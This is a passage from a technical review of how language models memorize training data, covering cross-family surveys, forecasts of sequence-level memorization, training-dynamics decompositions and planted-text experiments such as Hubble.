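Only the effect of model size held clearly in other model families, although Carlini and colleagues had expected them to follow the whole pattern. T5 is a family of models that fill in missing tokens instead of continuing a text. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for the GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion. T5 models also memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196. The group with fewer copies consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

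The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. Larger OPT models memorized more than smaller ones, but even the 66-billion-parameter model completed a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful data preparation or the difference in training data explained the gap.

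Recent models show equally large differences. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, indexed the full training data of Comma (7 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (32 billion). They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents, sampled ten outputs per prompt and counted how often an output reproduced the document's next 50 tokens.

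| Copies of the 100-token sequence | Comma 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% (938 prompts) | 0.2% (86 prompts) |
| 2 to 9 | 1.1% (36 prompts) | 0.9% (703 prompts) |
| 10 or more | 48.5% (26 prompts) | 2.8% (211 prompts) |

The share rises with copy count in both models. The 48.5% figure comes from only 26 prompts, and "10 or more" can mean 12 copies in one dataset and thousands in the other. Still, the table does not support the idea that a given number of copies has the same effect in every model, or that the larger of two models from different developers memorizes more.

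The measured extraction rate also depends on what counts as success. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs in these tests contained the true continuation, but 9.0% to 13.6% contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from somewhere in the training data. Checking only the original document therefore misses most of the copying. For Comma, 19% of these long matches began with 50 tokens that occur exactly once in its training data. Extraction evidently does not require many copies, although a count of exact copies leaves out near-duplicates.

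### Twenty models in six families

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* is the broadest recent survey. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, from six families with public training data. They divided each family's data into domains, such as Wikipedia or one programming language, and sampled 300,000 sequences from each. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding.

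The rates below are the published counts of memorized sequences divided by the number sampled.

| Family | Domains | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (code only) | 21 | 1B: 6.8% | 7B: 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 | 14 | 1B: 0.93% | 32B: 2.3% |
| OLMo 3 | 48 | 7B: 1.1% | 32B: 1.7% |
| OpenLLaMA | 6 | 3B: 1.3% | 13B: 1.7% |
| Pythia | 17 | 160M: 0.04% | 12B: 0.21% |
| OLMo 1 | 19 | 1B: 0.10% | 7B: 0.20% |

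These rates give each domain equal weight, regardless of how much of the training data it supplied, so they do not estimate the share of the whole training set that a model memorized.

Within every family, larger models memorized more. Chen and colleagues describe the growth as nearly log-linear, but its rate varied with model size. Pythia's count of memorized examples more than tripled between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, then rose by only 27% between 1 billion and 12 billion. OLMo 2's count grew fastest at the top of its size range, by 39% between 13 billion and 32 billion.

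Memorization rates differ much more between model families than between sizes within a family. Chen and colleagues report differences of up to 100 times between families. At 1 billion parameters, the rates for StarCoder and OLMo 1 differ by a factor of 67, whereas going from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the count by 1.2 in StarCoder and 2.0 in OLMo 1. A model's family is therefore a better guide than its size to how much of its training data it has memorized.

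Google's surveys of its own models, which use 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, support the same conclusion. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found almost the same memorization rate in the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized less, and all four had lower rates than earlier Google models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a similar result for the Gemini 2 generation, from a sample of more than 700,000 documents. *VaultGemma* (2025) attributes the decline across Gemma generations to changes in architecture and training recipe, but does not isolate the effect of either.

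Model size may matter more beyond the range of these surveys. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes an experiment on memorizing Wikipedia pages in which Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce more than 10% of the control pages before the experiment began. The smaller Llama 3.1 models showed no comparable memorization. This is weaker evidence than a planned survey would give, because the finding was incidental and each group had at most a few hundred pages.

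### Structured text and common words

Chen and colleagues sorted the domains into structured text, such as code and mathematics, semi-structured text, such as legal documents, and free text. Structured text made up a large part of what the models memorized, but its share fell as models grew, while the share of free text rose. In OpenLLaMA, structured text went from 65.9% at 3 billion parameters to 58.7% at 13 billion, and free text from 21.9% to 28.1%. In OLMo 3, structured text went from 49.0% at 7 billion to 44.4% at 32 billion, and free text from 44.7% to 47.7%.

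These shares depend on how many domains of each type the sample contained. Structured text made up 31% of the OLMo 3 sample (15 of 48 domains) but 49% of the memorized sequences, so the model memorized it more readily than other text. Free text made up half the sample and slightly less than half of the memorized sequences. The classes are also broad. In OLMo 2, one of the largest sources of memorized "free text" was a collection of instruction examples that mixes several document types.

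The largest OpenLLaMA model memorized more code than the smallest, even though code's share fell. The count for code from GitHub rose by 22%, while the count for pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, doubled. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models understand language better, which helps them memorize prose. Another possibility is that even small models have memorized much of the most repetitive code, which leaves more room for growth in other text.

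They also compared how often the tokens in memorized and unmemorized sequences occur in the training data. Memorized sequences had more frequent tokens on average, and this average fell as model size increased within a family. This comparison concerns the frequency of individual tokens, not the number of copies of a sequence. The figures exclude OLMo 3 and are approximate because the search index tokenized text differently from most of the models.

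Part of the shift with model size follows from how the average is calculated. If a model memorized the whole sample, the average token frequency of its memorized sequences would equal the sample's, so that average must approach the sample's as a model memorizes more. The token frequencies of memorized and unmemorized sequences also overlapped heavily. Many sequences of common tokens were not memorized and some sequences of rare tokens were, so token frequency alone is a poor predictor of whether a model has memorized a particular text.

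### More training data: OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

OLMo 3 memorized a smaller share of its sample than OLMo 2 at the same size. At 7 billion parameters, the rates were 1.14% for OLMo 3 and 1.44% for OLMo 2. At 32 billion, the rates were 1.70% and 2.29%, respectively. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to OLMo 3's larger training set of about 6 trillion tokens, and argue that the absolute number of memorized sequences stayed about the same or increased.

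The rate can fall while the total holds steady, because the total is the rate multiplied by the size of the training set. At 32 billion parameters the rate fell by 26%, so the total would stay the same if the training set were 35% larger. A fixed capacity, and the dilution that follows from it, would produce this pattern.

The published counts, about 245,000 memorized sequences for OLMo 3 32B and 96,284 for OLMo 2 32B, cannot confirm this because the OLMo 3 sample was 3.4 times as large. Multiplying the rates by the size of each training set would not confirm it either, because the samples gave every domain equal weight.

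The two samples also contained different kinds of text. Half the OLMo 3 domains were web pages on particular topics, while the OLMo 2 sample had proportionally more mathematics and instruction data. Results were mixed in the domains that both samples included. OLMo 3 32B memorized 1,802 of 300,000 Wikipedia sequences, fewer than the roughly 2,500 that OLMo 2 32B memorized in each of its two Wikipedia samples. But it memorized more sequences from scientific papers on arXiv, 6,478 compared with 5,389 for OLMo 2. A larger training set should have lowered both counts if nothing else had changed. The overall drop fits dilution, but the different mix of domains could also have caused it.

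### Factors that occur together

In real training data, texts with many copies tend to be simple and to come from a few kinds of source. The sequences that all four GPT-Neo models completed were mostly code and widely copied licences. A survey can show that models memorize such texts, but not how much of that memorization is due to the number of copies, the simple wording or the type of document.

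The exceptions suggest that a text's simplicity has its own effect. Carlini and colleagues found that when the largest GPT-Neo model completed a sequence with few copies, the sequence was usually easy to continue. When the model failed to complete a sequence with thousands of copies, its output often differed from the original only in unimportant characters. Regressions on individual sequences can adjust for measured factors, and experiments with planted texts can change the copy count while keeping the text the same.

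Differences in memorization between model families are harder to explain, because the models also differ in data, deduplication, tokenization and training settings. Comparing models within a family removes many of these differences. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B memorized up to 50% less than a larger model in the same family trained on identical data. The test subtracted a reference model's score, so the larger model's better prediction of ordinary code is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

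Most surveys do not make this subtraction, so predictable text inflates their counts. Cooper and colleagues found many false positives with 10-token continuations and almost none with 50-token ones. Chen and colleagues used 32-token continuations in their survey of 20 models, a length between those two, and did not test texts from outside the training data to measure the false-positive rate.

This inflation probably grows with model size. Tiwari and colleagues applied their test for common text to OPT and LLaMA models of different sizes. The number of reproduced sequences rose with model size both before and after they removed common text, but the proportion left after removal generally fell. They used a different threshold for each model, which may have affected how much the proportion fell. Raw counts therefore probably overstate how fast memorization grows with model size.

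## Predicting memorization one sequence at a time

For texts with 100 copies in the training data, a survey can estimate what share a model will memorize, but not which ones. A developer whose training data include a few medical records needs to know whether the model will memorize those particular records, ideally before paying for the full training run.

### Forecasts from small models and early checkpoints

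In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested two simple forecasts on the Pythia models, which all process the same data in the same order. They counted a sequence as memorized if a model, given the sequence's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding. One forecast is that the 12-billion-parameter model will memorize whatever a smaller, fully trained Pythia model has memorized. The other makes the same prediction from an early checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model.

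Precision is the share of flagged sequences that the finished large model memorized. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized sequences that the forecast flagged. The table gives both, along with the approximate compute each forecast uses as a share of the compute for the full training run.

| Forecast for Pythia 12B | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
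| 1.4B model, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B model, fully trained | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B checkpoint after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 6.9B model, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B checkpoint after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B checkpoint after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

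The checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had not processed any others.

Missed cases matter more than false alarms, which lead the developer to abandon a cheap trial run that could have continued. After a missed case, the developer pays for the full run and gets a model that can output the sensitive text. Precision is high throughout the table, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model does not memorize 45% of the sequences that the large model memorizes. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. With the corrected figures, Biderman and colleagues advise against treating a small model's failure to memorize a text as evidence that the large model won't memorize it.

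The low recall follows largely from how few sequences the small models memorize. By definition,

$$\text{recall}=\text{precision}\times\frac{\text{sequences the small model memorized}}{\text{sequences the large model memorized}}$$

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model the ratio is 0.554/0.926, or 0.60, so recall could not have exceeded 60% even if every flagged sequence had been correct. Accepting partial matches from the small model could flag more sequences but would lower precision somewhat. The published figures count only exact matches.

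With similar compute, a fully trained small model has higher recall than a partially trained large one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe this result the other way round in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, but the figures above do not support that. They list forecasting the memorization of individual sequences as an open problem.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A forecast based on another model does not explain why a text is memorable. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) looked for explanations in the texts. They took the sequences memorized by the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, along with a random 3% of the training data, and sorted them into three categories.

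- Recitation covers sequences with at least six copies, such as Bible verses, software licences and website boilerplate. Even in the deduplicated data, some 32-token passages had thousands of copies.
- Reconstruction covers sequences that repeat a phrase or count upwards, such as "181 182 183". A model can complete these without having trained on them.
- Recollection covers everything else, so these sequences have at most five copies and no simple pattern.

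The threshold is six copies because the perplexities of memorized and unmemorized sequences differed most at that number. They were almost identical for sequences with very many copies.

Some sequences classed as recollection are probably more complicated cases of reconstruction. Much of the recollected code follows patterns that Prashanth and colleagues' rules for templates did not catch, such as a series of nearly identical functions numbered 5, 6 and so on. Other recollected passages circulate in many slightly different versions, such as a Bible passage with four exact copies and a court's statement of a legal standard with five. Prashanth and colleagues checked whether these versions explained the memorization, and found that recollection candidates with more similarly worded texts were memorized no more often, and sometimes less often. They suggest that the model memorizes small differences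 in translation or numbering.

All three categories grow with model size, but at very different rates.

| Memorized sequences | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

Prashanth and colleagues report that recollection rose from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. The counts in the table give 13.3% for the largest model, which fits the trend better because the 6.9-billion-parameter model is at 12.5%. The published percentages and the counts also differ on a result about training time. The percentages show reconstruction jumping from 3.0% to 4.1% near the end of the 12-billion-parameter run, which they interpret as a possible breakthrough in learning complex templates. The counts give 2.9%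 at the end and show no jump.

The small rise in reconstruction suggests that even a model with 70 million parameters can continue most simple patterns. Larger models use their extra capacity disproportionately to memorize texts with few copies, which matters for privacy because a person's address may occur only once or twice.

### Predicting memorization from properties of the text

Prashanth and colleagues then tried to predict memorization with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

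$$P(\text{memorized})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_jw_jf_j\right)}$$

Here $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$ for the sequence, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Some features compare the sequence with the rest of the data, such as its copy count, the number of texts with similar meaning or wording, and how common its tokens are. Others depend only on the sequence and describe whether it follows a template and how far a compression method can shrink it. The remaining features are the perplexities of the prompt, the continuation and the whole sequence.

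They fitted a separate regression for each category and compared the result with a single regression for all sequences. Three regressions might do better simply because they have more weights to adjust, so the comparison also included the best three-way split that a program could find. The program split the sequences by compressibility and then by copy count. The hand-made categories gave better-calibrated probabilities and higher accuracy than either alternative, except on recollection candidates, where precision was low. The program could split features only at their quartiles, so it may have missed better divisions.

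The regression weights suggest four patterns.

#### Extra copies matter little beyond about five

Among recollection candidates, sequences with more copies were more likely to be memorized. Among recitation candidates, copy count had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence that additional copies make no difference. The regressions include the perplexity of the continuation under the trained model. If extra copies make a continuation more predictable, and the model reproduces it for that reason, the regression attributes the effect of the copies to perplexity. The regressions also capture only linear effects, while in a log-linear trend each additional copy adds less than the one before. The result may therefore be consistent with the log-linear rise that Carlini and colleagues found up to 900 copies.

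#### Predictable continuations help

Low perplexity on the continuation was strongly associated with memorization in every category. The association is partly circular, because Prashanth and colleagues measured perplexity with the finished model, after memorization had already lowered it. A developer could not use this feature before training, since measuring it requires the finished model.

#### Surprising prompts may help

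For recitation and recollection candidates, high prompt perplexity raised the predicted chance of memorization. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that a surprising prompt often precedes only one continuation and so acts as a unique cue. A prompt such as "The court held that" precedes many different continuations, and interference theory predicts that each weakens the model's memory of the others.

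The evidence for this pattern is mixed. The paper's introduction associates recitation with predictable prompts, the opposite of its regression result. The three perplexity features also overlap, since the perplexity of the whole sequence depends almost entirely on those of its two halves, so a regression can shift weight among them with little effect on its predictions. Prashanth and colleagues warn that regression weights can be spurious, and they also ran more general tests of dependence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, found that sequences with surprising prompts were memorized less. This is compatible with the regression result if surprising prompts usually precede surprising continuations, which are hard to reproduce, but help memorization when the continuations are equally predictable.

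#### Rare tokens hinder recollection

A recollection candidate was more likely to be memorized if it contained no rare tokens. The proposed reason is that a rare token starts with a low probability, so training has to raise that probability further before greedy decoding will choose the token. This result concerns extraction, but Prashanth and colleagues also cite work on machine translation in which rare tokens were associated with more counterfactual memorization.

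### Redundancy within a sequence

The text features include compressibility, which is high when a sequence repeats itself. Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of redundancy in 1,000 sequences and reported that 79% of the memorized ones had low redundancy. Altering half of the prompt's 32 tokens reduced the overlap between Pythia 12B's output and the true continuation by 0.16 for low-redundancy sequences and 0.08 for high-redundancy ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a prompt repeats itself, the unaltered tokens can make up for the altered ones.

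The 79% figure is hard to compare with other results because it averages over models of all sizes and over eight definitions of memorization, all looser than an exact match. The strictest definition required the output to contain more than 80% of the pairs of adjacent tokens in the true continuation, and the loosest required only more than 5%. The paper also contradicts itself on the effect of redundancy. It lists as a finding that low redundancy makes text harder to memorize, but concludes that models prefer low-redundancy text.

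A much larger study found that the more varied a text's tokens are, the less accurately models reproduce it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, gave OLMo-1B 100-token prompts from 240,000 training sequences and counted the token edits needed to turn each output into the true continuation. This count had a correlation of about 0.6 with the continuation's entropy, a measure of how varied its tokens are. When they pooled all sequences that needed the same number of edits and calculated one entropy for each group, the correlation rose to 0.97.

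Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for 36% of the variance for single sequences and 94% for groups. Pooling removes the differences between sequences in the same group, which a forecast for one sequence has to predict. Huang and colleagues accordingly state that their method cannot predict memorization of individual sequences. The relation is also not specific to memorized text, since the grouped correlation was again about 0.97 on test questions published after the training data of OLMo 2 7B were collected. Much of the relation therefore reflects how easy a text is to predict, whether or not the model trained on it.

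Low variety in a text can help a model predict parts of it but hinder exact memorization. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which models trained repeatedly on the same random string. If the string had low entropy, the models guessed its characters more accurately at first but took longer to memorize it. They reached perfect accuracy first on strings drawn from 13 or 26 different characters, and last or not at all on strings drawn from two or four. One possible reason is that in a two-character string the same short run occurs many times with different characters after it, so the model has few unique cues to what comes next.

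### How training updates strengthen and weaken a memory

Copy count and redundancy are fixed before training begins. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied what training itself does to the loss on a particular text. They split the change in loss at each update into contributions from different sources:

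$$\text{change in loss on }x=-\sum_{\rho}\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u_\rho\rVert\;\cos\left(\Phi(x),u_\rho\right)$$

The sources $\rho$ are the texts in the current batch, the weight decay, and the momentum carried over from earlier batches. The vector $u_\rho$ is what the optimizer subtracts from the parameters because of source $\rho$. The vector $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the straight line between the old and new parameters. This averaging makes the equation exact.

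Each contribution is a product of three factors:

- Sensitivity, $\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert$, is how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts when the parameters move.
- Update size, $\lVert u_\rho\rVert$, is how far the source moves the parameters.
- Alignment, $\cos(\Phi(x),u_\rho)$, is how well the direction of that movement suits $x$. Positive alignment lowers the loss, negative alignment raises it, and an alignment of zero leaves it unchanged.

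For example, suppose the sensitivity is 2. If the text's own contribution to the update has size 0.01 and alignment 0.3, it lowers the loss by $2\times0.01\times0.3=0.006$. If the rest of the batch contributes an update ten times as large with an alignment of only −0.05, it raises the loss by 0.01. A slightly negative alignment from the rest of the batch can therefore outweigh the text's own contribution.

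Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, focusing on the 1-billion-parameter model. They took 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected sequences, and two control groups of 32 with similar copy counts that the finished model could not reproduce. They excluded code and simple patterns. At each saved checkpoint, they simulated an update on a batch of other training text and measured its effect on the sequences. They also simulated an update on each sequence itself.

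Memorized sequences aligned better with their own updates than the controls did. For most of training, the average alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. From update 256 onwards, the recited sequences also aligned negatively with updates from other training text, and this effect grew until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against the recited sequences. Both effects were concentrated in the model's lowest layers.

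Other training text constantly overwrites the memory of a recited sequence, and the model has to see new copies to restore it. For recollected sequences, the average alignment with other training text was close to zero. Their memory lies in directions that updates from other text hardly disturb, so a few copies can be enough.

This is direct evidence of the interference and fading that theory predicts. Much-copied text such as licences and scripture suffers more, and the theory suggests this is because it shares many phrases with texts that continue differently, though Eichin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Freedom from interference is not enough for memorization, because the control sequences also had alignments near zero. Stronger alignment with their own updates distinguished the recollected sequences from the controls.

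The measurements are approximate because the Pythia checkpoints do not include the optimizer's internal state. Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated how the optimizer would have scaled each update. They also could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences listed as memorized by the models, probably because of small numerical differences between computing systems. Only a small fraction of tokens changed, but one wrong token in 32 is enough to fail the test.

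### Predicting memorization early in training

Eichin and colleagues used these measurements to predict which of the 128 sequences the finished model would reproduce. They fitted a linear classifier to five-sixths of the sequences, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every sequence. The features were the loss, the sensitivity, the size of the sequence's own update, and the alignments with that update, with other training text and with weight decay.

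| Pythia 1B | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 updates | Alignment, sensitivity and update size | 75.0% |
| 10,000 updates | Loss | 84.4% |
| 10,000 updates | All | 90.6% |
| 40,000 updates | All | 96.1% |

The full run takes about 143,000 updates, so 10,000 is 7% of it. The added features helped more in larger models. After 10,000 updates of the 6.9-billion-parameter run, accuracy was 77.3% with the loss alone and 88.3% with all features. A large model also has low loss on unmemorized text, so the loss is a weaker signal of memorization.

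The sample is small: 90.6% accuracy is 116 correct predictions out of 128, eight more than with the loss alone, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 95%. The accuracy at 40,000 updates is also the highest of all the checkpoints tested, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly.

Eichin and colleagues' early signal for recollected sequences is at least as likely to reflect general predictability or near-duplicates as the early memorization they infer from it. These models make one and a half passes through their data, and the first 10,000 updates cover about a tenth of the first pass. By then, a sequence with one copy has only about a 10% chance of having come up, and one with five copies about 40%. Much of the early signal must therefore come from general predictability or near-duplicates. The forecast is no less accurate as a result, but it is poor evidence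 that the model had already memorized the texts.

Removing parameters gives stronger evidence that the measurements are related to memorization. Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters of the 1-billion-parameter model, excluding those that represent input tokens, by how much they had contributed to lowering the loss on the 64 memorized sequences. Using measurements up to update 2,000, they set the top 0.02% to zero in the finished model, which could then reproduce almost none of the sequences. With measurements from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough. The smaller removals raised the average loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1.

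But an exact-match test cannot show that the information is gone. Removing one first-layer attention head, a component that passes information between token positions, also stopped the model from reproducing most of the memorized sequences. So the removed parameters may be ones the model needs to reproduce long passages in general.

### Why accuracy on a balanced sample is misleading

Half of the 128 sequences were memorized. In the training data, memorized sequences are rare: Biderman and colleagues give 1.62% for Pythia 12B. If $b$ is this base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of unmemorized sequences that the classifier wrongly flags, then

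$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose the classifier from 40,000 updates is equally accurate on memorized and unmemorized sequences, so $r=0.961$ and $f=0.039$. Out of a million sequences, 16,200 are memorized and 983,800 are not. The classifier correctly flags $0.961\times16{,}200$, or about 15,600, and wrongly flags $0.039\times983{,}800$, or about 38,400. Its precision is therefore 15,600 out of 54,000, or 29%, whereas on the balanced sample it would be 96%.

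The table applies the same base rate to the other forecasts. The row for the 1.4-billion-parameter model uses its published precision and recall.

| Forecast for a million sequences | Memorized and flagged | Memorized but missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 16,200 | 0 | – | 98.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B has memorized it | 9,000 | 7,200 | 700 | 93% | 99.2% |
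| Classifier at 10,000 updates | 14,700 | 1,500 | 92,500 | 14% | 90.6% |
| Classifier at 40,000 updates | 15,600 | 600 | 38,400 | 29% | 96.1% |

Labeling every sequence as unmemorized is more accurate than using either classifier, though it misses every memorized sequence. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model trained to predict memorization did better on unmemorized content, which is easier and less useful to identify.

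The calculation overstates the classifiers' precision because it uses the base rate of a 12-billion-parameter model, and the 1-billion-parameter model they were tested on memorizes less. Even in the larger model, recollected sequences, which are often the most sensitive, make up only about 0.2% of the data. A classifier for those sequences alone, with the same error rates, would have a precision of about 5%. The rarity of recollected sequences may also help explain the low precision that Prashanth and colleagues found for recollection.

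Whether such a forecast is useful depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A developer who deletes every sequence flagged at 40,000 updates loses 5.4% of the data and removes 96% of what the model would have memorized, which may be worthwhile. If someone has to review each flagged sequence by hand, most of that work is wasted on false alarms. Raising the precision to 90% at the same recall would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 570. A sample with 64 unmemorized sequences is far too small to establish a rate that low, because the true rate could be above 4% even if none of them were flagged.

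## Experiments that plant texts in the training data

Unlike a survey, an experiment can separate the effect of how many times a text is repeated from the effect of its simple wording. Researchers collect a set of texts, randomly choose how many copies of each to insert in the training data, and train a model on the result.

Let $Y(c)$ be the model's score on a text, such as its average log-probability, if the training data contain $c$ copies. Comparing the texts that have $c$ copies with those that have none gives

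$$\mathbb{E}[Y(c)\mid c\text{ copies}]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid\text{none}]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(c)-Y(0)\mid c\text{ copies}]}_{\text{effect of the copies}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid c\text{ copies}]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid\text{none}]}_{\text{difference between the texts}}$$

In a survey the last term can be large, because a much-copied text such as a number sequence is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it. A lottery makes the term zero on average, since the texts that get 256 copies are no simpler than those that get none, leaving only the average effect of the copies. That effect is counterfactual memorization with all copies of a text withheld at once, averaged over texts instead of over many training runs.

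The calculation assumes that the planted texts occur nowhere else in the training data and that the copies of one text do not affect the model's score on another. The second assumption is wrong in some experiments.

### Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. They trained each combination once with planted texts and once without, for eight models in total. The smaller training set is the first fifth of the larger one.

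The planted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chats and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, with fewer texts at the higher counts. They inserted each copy whole between two ordinary documents, and deleted 7,540 ordinary documents that matched a planted text to keep the copy counts correct. The planted texts total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. The models with planted texts did no worse on general benchmarks than those without.

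With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion on nearly all tasks, an effect called dilution. Among the models trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same copy count, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. These results confirm the surveys' findings on copies and size without the surveys' main weakness, because both sizes were trained on the same planted texts and web data.

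Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the training set. If only relative frequency mattered, 80 copies among 500 billion tokens would have the same effect as 16 among 100 billion. The experiment has no group with 80 copies, and comparing equal counts shows that a larger training set weakens memorization, but not by how much. It is also unclear why this happens. A larger set leaves less capacity per text, but it also puts more updates between the copies, giving interference and weight decay more time to act. Results from further Hubble models, which received the texts during only part of training, show that when a text is planted also matters.

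Dilution also requires the number of copies of a text to stay fixed. A developer who adds more web pages to a training set may add more copies of that text.

### How many copies it takes

The number of copies needed for memorization depends on how memorization is measured. With 4 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss on planted Wikipedia passages than on passages from the same collection that were randomly left out. It did not reproduce the planted passages significantly more often than the left-out ones until they had 16 copies. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

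Loss is much more sensitive than exact reproduction. Suppose a few copies raise the probability of a typical token from 0.3 to 0.4. The average loss falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29, which is easy to detect across many passages. But the probability of generating 50 such tokens in a row is still only $0.4^{50}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

Four copies is therefore the lowest count at which this number of passages gave a significant difference, not the point at which memorization begins. A larger sample might have shown a difference at one copy. The figure also describes averages, and deciding whether one particular passage was in the training data is harder than detecting a difference between groups.

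Whether a test detects memorization also depends on its format. Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model fills in a blank in a sentence. They planted some as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the multiple-choice ones in the fill-in format, accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose, so a test using only that format would have missed the memorization.

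### Personal details and popular books

Each planted biography uses a template to give nine details about an invented person, including a name, nationality, birth date, university, occupation, email address and random identifier. Wei and colleagues found that the model memorized occupations, email addresses and identifiers differently from the other details, even though every detail in a biography was copied the same number of times. The number of times a document is copied therefore does not determine which of its facts a model will reproduce.

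Accuracy depends heavily on what the tester already knows. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies when the prompt contained most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. Results for the chats also depended on which detail was given. Each chat had a random username and reflected a persona, such as a set of hobbies. The models picked the right persona out of ten hardly more often than chance when given the username. When given the persona, they picked the right username at most 34% of the time, for chats with 64 copies.

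Wei and colleagues expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize than passages from unpopular ones, because the web contains more discussion of popular books. They measured popularity by download counts from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference. The 8-billion-parameter models gave passages from popular books a slightly higher probability and reproduced them slightly more often.

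This is a weak test of one kind of rarity, how much a text differs from other training texts. A book with many downloads may not have many pages about it in the training data, and pages about a book may not resemble its prose. Deleting matching documents also removed some of the quotations that might have given popular books an advantage. At these scales, general discussion of a book seems to matter much less than the number of copies of the passage.

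### Book passages and the start of the context window

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) planted longer passages than Hubble's. Each was a book excerpt of 8,192 tokens, which filled the model's context window (the text it can process at once). They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2% from Project Gutenberg and the rest from educational web pages. They divided the passages into groups of 500 and included between 1 and 128 copies of each passage, depending on its group.

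The table gives the longest continuation that each model reproduced exactly when prompted with the first 50 tokens of a passage. The numbers in parentheses are counts of passages out of 500.

| Copies | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
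| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With fewer than 8 copies, no model reproduced even 50 tokens. With 128 copies, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens, about the length of a short story, for half of the passages. The entries for the smaller models are their best cases and are a poor guide to a typical passage. Still, the largest model needed only about a quarter as many copies as the smallest to reproduce several thousand tokens.

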